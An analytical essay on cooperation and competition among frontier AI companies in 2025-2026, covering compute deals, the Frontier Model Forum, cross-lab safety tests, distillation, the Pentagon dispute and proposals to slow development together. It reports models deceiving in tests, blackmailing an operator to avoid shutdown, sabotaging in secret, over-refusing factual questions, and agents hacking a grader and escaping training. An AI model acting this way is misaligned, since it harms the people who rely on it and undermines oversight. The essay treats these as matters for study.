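A company that rents computing capacity from a rival can lose it. Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceX about $9.3bn a quarter by the end of 2026, nearly as much as its entire compute bill for the third quarter. From January, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice on part of this capacity. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and that SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. After the initial periods, however, SpaceX can end the agreements without any reason.

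SpaceX has its own reasons not to pool compute with Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5bn. SpaceX told regulators in June that it did not depend on Anthropic, because it could "easily" rent the chips to someone else while they were scarce. That was plausible, but finding another customer able to pay $3.1bn a month would be harder. If chips became plentiful, bargaining power would shift to Anthropic, which could threaten to leave.

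A rival that rents out compute may also fail to deliver it. In July a lawsuit sought to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, alleging that they lacked permits, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. Google's own contract with SpaceX let it leave if SpaceX had not provided the chips by 30 September, after a month's grace (The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026)).

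Any such arrangement leaks some information. The landlord knows how many chips the tenant rents and how fast that number is growing. It can also measure electricity use, which can reveal a large training run because the chips start and stop together, making power use rise and fall in a pattern that serving customers does not produce. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its needs and use it to compete, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

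The most valuable thing a tenant keeps in a rented data center is its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Chips need the weights to answer customers' questions. Anyone who copied them would have the whole model, whereas distillation yields only an imitation. Tenants encrypt the weights in storage and on the network, and newer chips can also keep them encrypted in memory and prove to the tenant which software is running. But a landlord has physical access to all its servers, and in October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere showed that a person with such access could defeat some of these protections with less than $1,000 of equipment.

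Contracts give tenants some of the protection that the technology does not. SpaceX agreed that Google would keep all rights in its models and data. If SpaceX broke that promise, Google could sue, and SpaceX's other tenants would have reason to leave. These consequences probably deter theft better than encryption does, since a landlord would be risking billions a month in rent for a model that will be outdated within a year.

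A tenant can also limit its risk by choosing which work to run on a rival's machines. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would use Colossus mainly for inference (answering users' requests). That still exposes the weights, but it keeps training data and methods off the rival's machines. Inference is also easier to move than training, because a company can split it into many small jobs at different sites, whereas a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips. Anthropic's software can use several kinds of chip, so if one supplier raises its price or withdraws, Anthropic can shift some of the work to another.

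### Stargate

Stargate is the best-known attempt to share the cost of AI data centres. OpenAI announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the software and cloud company Oracle, the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX, and SoftBank. They said the new company would invest $500bn in American data centres over four years, starting with $100bn immediately. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

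Stargate pooled money and expertise but not rivals' compute, because none of OpenAI's partners competed with it in building frontier models. OpenAI wanted computers, Oracle wanted a customer, and SoftBank and MGX wanted a return on their investment. They should have found it much easier to cooperate than OpenAI and Anthropic would.

But six months after the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate had not completed a deal for a single data centre, and that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about important terms, including where to build. The near-term goal had shrunk to building one small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. Son admitted in August 2025 that the project was taking longer than expected.

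In July 2025, without waiting for the joint venture, OpenAI agreed directly with Oracle to develop another 4.5 gigawatts, under a contract reportedly worth $300bn over about five years. It called these data centres Stargate too, so the name came to cover both the joint venture and separate contracts. In September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites. OpenAI would develop three with Oracle and two with SoftBank, and planned capacity rose to nearly 7 gigawatts.

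The main site is in Abilene, Texas, where construction began before the Stargate announcement. The developer Crusoe puts up the buildings, Oracle fills them with Nvidia chips and runs them, and OpenAI rents the computing power. By late September 2025 OpenAI was using the first of eight planned buildings, which together were to draw about 1.2 gigawatts. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the site after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

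At Abilene each company has a separate job and bills the next one for it, so the companies don't have to settle disagreements by a vote. The partners in the joint venture had to choose sites together, and SoftBank and OpenAI argued about this, among other things. SoftBank also had an interest in an energy company that wanted to develop some of the sites, so the argument may have been partly about money. But if a lender and its customer could not quickly agree on sites, two competitors would probably do worse, because each would also worry about helping the other.

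### What it costs Anthropic to provide for itself

Anthropic's filings show how expensive it is for one company to secure enough compute on its own. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.9bn on compute and infrastructure, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. About $5bn of that went to compute on short-term contracts, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute on long-term ones (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic attributed its $567m operating loss mainly to this compute and to $2bn of charges for matching charitable donations.

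Anthropic did not say how much more it paid. If long contracts had cost a third less, the same compute would have cost $3.3bn, saving Anthropic about $1.7bn in a single quarter, three times its operating loss. That is roughly how much Anthropic lost by forecasting its growth so badly. A pool with spare chips would have avoided some of that cost, but only if another member had been willing to lend them for less than the market price.

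Companies that order compute early can avoid short-term prices but risk ordering too much. By November Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4bn on compute and infrastructure over the coming years. That total excludes a further $150bn to $175bn of expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). In the 12 months from October 2026, $69.8bn falls due, slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, though the company had enough cash to pay for now.

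Anthropic may never have to pay about $214bn of the commitments, because they depend on conditions such as a supplier raising the money to build, or because they can be cancelled. It pays for most of the rest only as suppliers deliver. But if its growth stopped, it would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments.

Sharing a building with OpenAI would not reduce the amount of computing Anthropic wants, so the $895bn is not the cost of refusing to pool. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows Anthropic's capacity growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. The avoidable part of the spending is for compute that Anthropic buys in a hurry or orders and does not need, and nobody can know how large that part is until the contracts end.

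Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies will build and manage data centres for its sole use, and it will lease the chips. This independence is also expensive. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn towards the chip rent, at 9% interest that Anthropic can leave to accumulate (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a debt of $10bn grows to $15.4bn in five years. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, while the chip leases run for five, so Anthropic will be paying for electricity long after it has replaced the first chips (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

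### Proposals for a shared public facility

Some researchers and politicians want governments to build a shared facility instead. Their usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest machines alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited CERN in February 2025 when she announced a €20bn fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Colossus 1 has more than twice as many chips as one of these would, and Anthropic's payments for the next 12 months are about three times the fund.

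Competition between companies is a bigger obstacle than size. CERN's members were not already building rival colliders to sell the results, whereas AI companies would keep their own data centres after a public one opened. The public centre would bid for the same scarce chips and, if it trained frontier models, add one more competitor. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed banning development of the most advanced AI everywhere except in a single international consortium. That would end the duplication, but governments would have to enforce the ban against one another's companies, and whoever ran the consortium would have the kind of power that Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk.

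A facility that only tested models and did safety research would avoid most of this. It would need far fewer chips and would not compete with anyone, and companies could let it examine a model without handing over the weights. The companies would still build their own data centres at the same pace as before.

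## Cooperation on safety and security, and where it stopped

The leading AI companies already do a little of the work of a shared testing facility. Six of them exchange security warnings through a non-profit, and in summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In February 2026 OpenAI backed Anthropic's limits on military uses of AI, but about a day later it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

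### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. Each member has a seat on the board, and most fill it with someone from their policy staff.

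The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of about $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $3m on compute and infrastructure roughly every 40 minutes. The Forum also manages a $12m fund for outside research, supported by its four founding companies and several philanthropists. One of the fund's grants helped pay for a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone solve problems in a virus laboratory.

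In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They can report weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules); threats, such as a group trying to break into a company's systems; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

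A company loses little by sharing a jailbreak, because the same one often works on several companies' models and few customers choose a model for its resistance to a particular jailbreak. Reporting a dangerous capability is more awkward, because warning rivals about an unreleased model also reveals how far the company's research has got. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had shared information under the agreement, such as security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. These examples don't include dangerous capabilities. Members may have shared information about those too, but the Forum has published too little for outsiders to tell.

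Most of the Forum's public work is advice. By the end of July 2026 it had released 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* page, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks and securing AI agents. Later in the year it proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks that could help hackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four things to score: how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get working attack code would score far higher than one that takes an expert a week and yields only textbook information.

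The Forum cannot make a member follow its advice. By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### The joint tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

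All these models were already on sale, and OpenAI (2025) ran its tests through Anthropic's public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters that would have blocked the test questions. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's wider access to Claude before the results came out, but both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

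The clearest difference was in how the models handled questions they might not be able to answer. When OpenAI asked factual questions with web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. For every 100 questions on music and entertainment, Opus 4 refused 62 and gave about 19 right answers and 19 wrong ones, while Sonnet 4 refused 81 and gave about 5 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

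OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often. On OpenAI's questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. In a second test of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, and the Claude models made fewer mistakes mainly because they answered fewer questions.

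OpenAI found Claude slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, though the automated grader had wrongly marked some of Claude's answers as failures. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks, 100 times each, that gave the models an incentive to deceive someone. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that using it would give a much better result. The two companies' models deceived about equally often, and o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

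Anthropic tested for other kinds of harmful behaviour. It found none of the models "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than it had expected, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. OpenAI's o3 did best. Every model, including Anthropic's own, sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to shut it down. In tests of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this to their greater skill at long tasks.

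Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's and had designed its tests around them. OpenAI, for example, had developed nearly all of its deception tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller models. Some models also recognized that they were being tested and may have behaved better because of it. Anthropic said it was looking for the worst things a model might attempt, so its results show little about how often those things happen in ordinary use. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* noted that Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3.

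Each company learnt from the tests about weaknesses that its own staff might have missed. The tests also required about as little sacrifice as cooperation between rivals can. Neither company had to reveal an unreleased model, so the disclosure paradox did not arise. Bad results did little commercial harm, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks before publication and could say it had already improved on the models Anthropic tested.

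Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that safety-testing rival labs' models was becoming more important because millions of people now used AI every day (OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). But OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have published a second joint exercise. In the summer of 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone with an API account could attempt something similar, so this is little evidence of whether OpenAI is still willing to cooperate.

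### Sharing information about distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. On 6 April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help one another detect such copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) called it a "rare collaboration".

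Copying is hard to spot because each request can look innocent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes how someone can ask a model to grade an answer and explain the grade, then train another model on the explanation. A teacher might make the same request. The companies therefore look for patterns across many accounts, and the Forum's agreement lets them share the names and methods of suspected groups, along with technical traces of their activity.

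Suppose a developer wants 3 million answers and spreads its requests over 30,000 accounts at three companies. It sends only 100 questions from each account, which nobody would notice. If Anthropic discovers that the 10,000 accounts on its service share a few payment cards or network addresses, it can close them, but the developer can collect more answers from OpenAI and Google, and its model will still compete with Claude. If Anthropic shares what it found with those companies, it helps its rivals but also protects itself, and it loses no customer it wanted to keep.

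The companies also say that copying is a safety risk, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. That worry is reasonable for a model that can find security holes in software. Preventing copying would also serve the companies' commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors, and nothing in the arrangement shows which reason matters more to them.

Whether copying counts as wrongful depends partly on who does it. Helen Toner (2026), who was on OpenAI's board in 2023, told the US Senate that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor. The Forum's definition is not limited to Chinese companies, so it could also cover a member that secretly trained on another member's outputs. The members would find it much harder to cooperate against one of their own.

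Legal uncertainty also limits what the companies share. Rivals can warn each other about a fraudster, but a court might treat an agreement on which customers to refuse as a boycott. A warning might also reveal commercial details, such as how much a customer buys. In June 2026 the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Meanwhile, each company can reduce the legal risk by deciding for itself which accounts to close.

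Outside experts welcomed the sharing but doubted it would be enough. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described it as a "strong first step". *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the research group IAPS, judged the industry's defences necessary but insufficient and called for government action. It argued that limits on chip exports to China would help, because copying on a large scale still takes a lot of compute.

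### A shared position on open-weight models

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or stop misuse. OpenAI put more emphasis on distillation and the need for national rules that would let the government test new models quickly.

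Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw self-interest and warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they keep on their own computers, and a free model that does nearly as well can take their customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House, worried that researchers would lose access to Chinese models, which they can study and modify more freely than closed ones.

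Amodei's point about withdrawal is true, even though Anthropic benefits from making it. Whether it justifies restrictions depends on how dangerous the models are and how much others gain from using them, and a company that would profit from restrictions is a poor judge of both.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI has released an open-weight model and said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness". On 24 July it joined Meta, Microsoft and Google in signing a letter in support of open models, organised by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The Canadian developer Cohere also joined the call for open models (BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley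 heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026)).

Anthropic and OpenAI also differed over state law. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. The two companies agreed more easily on rules that would mostly burden other developers than on rules for themselves.

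### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each, and Anthropic's Claude was soon running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

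Amodei explained the refusal on 26 February. He said current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI could combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of doing either, but that a supplier could not decide how the armed forces used what they bought.

Altman told OpenAI's staff that evening that OpenAI had the same limits, and he defended Anthropic on television the next morning, 27 February. Later that day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label that would stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for classified work.

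OpenAI said it had kept its limits. Its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI could keep its safeguards in place and its engineers could monitor how the models were used. Altman said he had wanted to calm the dispute. He asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and opposed the action against Anthropic.

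In a memo to his staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei called OpenAI's account "safety theater" and accused Altman of "straight up lies" (Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). He thought OpenAI had cared more about placating its employees than preventing abuse. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

The companies' terms were closer than the memo suggests, but not the same. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits largely to existing law. American agencies can lawfully buy some kinds of personal data, for example, and could lawfully use a model to search it for patterns. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold even where the law allowed such uses. Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it looked opportunistic, and the Pentagon agreed to add wording against deliberate domestic surveillance,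 including with purchased data. OpenAI could fairly say that it had negotiated some of the limits Anthropic had failed to get by refusing. But Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get them, by making surveillance the issue on which people would judge the agreement.

### Why solidarity failed with this customer

Like copying by Chinese developers, the Pentagon's demand was a threat to all the companies, since a government that can punish one supplier for its terms can punish the others. The companies did not unite against it, but many employees of OpenAI and Google saw it as a common threat. Hundreds signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and more than 30 filed a brief on Anthropic's side when it sued in March.

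The size of the contract does not explain much either. Goldman reports that OpenAI's revenue was then running at $25bn a year and Anthropic's at more than $19bn, so $200m was about 1% of a year's revenue for each. But OpenAI could have lost much more than the contract by supporting Anthropic. It had just watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors and had reason to fear the same treatment.

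The best explanation is probably that OpenAI could win the customer Anthropic was losing. Suppose each company would give up a $200m contract to keep its limits in force. If both refuse, the Pentagon may give way. But if OpenAI expects someone else to sign, refusing costs it $200m and the Pentagon still gets a model without those limits. Signing at least brings in the money and gives OpenAI a chance to negotiate. xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok for all lawful purposes, so OpenAI could not have left the Pentagon without a supplier. Grok may not have been as good as Claude, but its availability weakened any threat to refuse.

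Nothing similar happens when companies share a jailbreak or a list of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gains no customers from OpenAI by keeping such a list to itself. Microsoft's conduct fits the same pattern. It sells a great deal to the Pentagon, but it had also invested in Anthropic and offered Claude to its own customers, so it stood to lose from the action against Anthropic. It filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

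A single dispute cannot rule out other explanations. Altman and Amodei already distrusted each other, and OpenAI may have thought its terms were good enough. OpenAI had also been more open to military work than its talk of shared limits implied. It dropped its explicit ban on military uses in 2024.

Anthropic, too, was becoming less willing to hold back while others went ahead. Goldman notes that shortly before the dispute peaked, the company revised its safety policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold off on developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make it safe.

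## The proposal of September 2026 to slow down together

Anthropic had stopped promising to hold back on its own, but on 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI models' capabilities.

Amodei had changed his mind since the summer for two reasons. The first was that AI was advancing much faster, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computers without being asked to, and had tried to hack into the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months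 a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He said milder incidents had also happened at Anthropic.

Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so nobody could study how to prevent either. Today's models can do both. He wrote that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

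### Three steps and whom they bind

In the first step, each frontier AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

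In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This step binds nobody until the companies agree, and Amodei warned that some useful forms of agreement were "legally challenging" and would need government support, since antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that compliance could be verified. Amodei did not insist on a strict order and expected some steps to be much harder than others.

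In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to let outsiders monitor how fast it was developing AI, but it had not yet agreed to slow down.

### The replies

Altman and Musk both responded favourably within days, as Karpf noted. OpenAI disclosed that talks about slowing down had been going on for several weeks, so the essay was probably an attempt to win public support for an idea that Amodei's competitors had already heard. They risked very little by responding favourably. Musk, for example, had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and he launched xAI a few months later.

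On 29 September, Google (which owns Google DeepMind), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that companies should set up: monitoring of their own models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

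The accord covers part of Amodei's first step, although an annual visit from an auditor would seem to satisfy the accord. It does not limit the pace of AI development or create legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Why a company does not slow down alone

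Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, because AI becomes safer and neither company falls behind. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows | 3 each | 0 for the first, 4 for the second |
| First company races | 4 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

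The first company does better by racing whatever the second one does. If the second slows down, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the second races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0, the worst result in the table, by slowing down. The same is true for the second company, so both race and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

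A promise to slow down helps only if the companies can find out who is breaking it. Suppose the first company secretly keeps racing, and the second has a probability d of discovering this in time to resume its own work. The first company gets 1 if it is discovered and 4 if it is not, for an average of 4 − 3d. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so it is the better choice when d is greater than one third.

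A d of one third is enough only if each company is certain that the other means to keep its promise. If the first company puts the probability that its rival means to do so at q, it should slow down only when q is at least (1 − d)/2d. It needs to be 50% confident in its rival when d is 50%, but only 12.5% confident when d is 80%. Good monitoring can therefore replace a great deal of trust, which matters when the leaders of the two companies have publicly accused each other of dishonesty.

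A bigger prize makes cheating harder to deter. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, d would have to be at least 78%. Companies are in roughly this position if they expect a small lead to grow by itself because they can use better AI to build better AI. They would also have to detect cheating quickly. If they take four months to notice that a rival has cheated, and a three-month lead is enough to win, d is effectively zero.

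Adding companies makes the promise harder to rely on. If a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to comply, the chance that all five comply is 59%.

### What two studies of AI races found

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner has taken, the more likely a disaster becomes.

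"Racing to the Precipice" found that more teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Enmity here means how much a team would mind another team winning. A team that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster has little reason to be careful if being careful means losing.

More surprisingly, they found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, which it could not tell without knowing its position. The leader, expecting this, has a reason to cut safety as well.

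The two calculations concern different information, so that result need not count against monitoring. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger comes from knowing who is ahead, while the payoffs above improve when companies know who is breaking a promise. An evaluator who reported only whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit would give its rivals most of the information about broken promises but little about who is ahead.

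Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield took a more hopeful view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies will cooperate more readily when they trust each other, gain more from cooperating, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by breaking ranks, and suffer more if nobody cooperates. Trust corresponds to q, and the other four factors correspond to the four numbers in the table. For example, if both companies thought an all-out race would be worth 0 to each of them instead of 1, a 25% chance of detection would be enough.

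These numbers can change. A law that made companies pay for the harm their models cause would reduce the gain from racing, as would customers who insisted on safe products. Askell and her colleagues also recommended joint research, more outside oversight and correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, since a company that wrongly believes its rivals are racing will race too.

These calculations all treat a company as one person with one aim, although its investors, researchers and chip suppliers may want different things. They also leave out the courts, which might forbid the agreement. The payoffs in the table assume that a lone racer builds its model safely. If its model could harm everyone, the 4 and the 0 are both too high, and it's hard to say whether racing would still be the better choice. But the table shows a single decision, while real companies release models every few months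 and can respond to a rival's cheating the next time. That makes cooperation somewhat easier than the table suggests, as long as no single lead is decisive.

### Objections to the plan

Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. He increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to Basu, and on the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei had tried to answer this objection in advance, writing that progress would still seem fast and that pacing did not mean halting model training. But this will not satisfy someone who thinks the United States needs every month of its lead, because pacing would still give up some of that lead.

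Trump's adviser David Sacks replied that companies wanting to slow down were free to do so by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so to some extent. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Anthropic postponed its next big training run in November. OpenAI argues in response to Sacks that careful companies need shared rules so that others do not leave them behind, and it said its own pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

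The payoffs support OpenAI's answer for a long slowdown but not for a short one. A company that delays a model by a few weeks might lose some sales but not the race. Sacks's reply is therefore a fair test of whether leaders mean what they say about danger, but it does not show that voluntary restraint could give researchers the year or two that Amodei wants.

China is a harder problem. If American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese developers keep working at their present speed, each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a month, and the lead would run out before Amodei's first extra year was over. Chinese progress would probably slow a little too, because some Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy, but nobody knows by how much.

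*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China while pursuing an AI safety agreement with it. Amodei also welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two policies are in tension, because China may want the controls lifted before it promises anything, but the controls would also give the United States something to offer.

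Critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. If every company slows down by the same amount, the company in front keeps its lead. Karpf pointed out that Amodei wanted to set the pace of a race his company was winning, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

Anthropic can answer that it accepted inspection before asking others to. Amodei has also moved towards Karpf's position on who should decide. His November essay asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law would take the decision away from the companies, although a company that helps write it can still shape it to its advantage. The favourable replies from Altman and Musk are weak evidence against the charge, because companies that are behind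 might also want the leader to slow down.

### What the evaluators have seen

Anthropic found its first embedded evaluator within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1bn in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it does not gain from a slower industry.

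METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is a more independent choice. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings. It can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and the design of its models, but METR may tell readers that it did so and whether the removal was justified.

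Anthropic used this right heavily in METR's first report under the arrangement, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

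The explanation is plausible, but it poses a problem for pacing, because the details that would convince OpenAI that Anthropic had slowed down are often the ones that would help OpenAI catch up. The disclosure paradox thus applies to promises to slow down as well as to inventions. An evaluator can avoid the problem if rivals accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence, so much depends on how far they trust METR.

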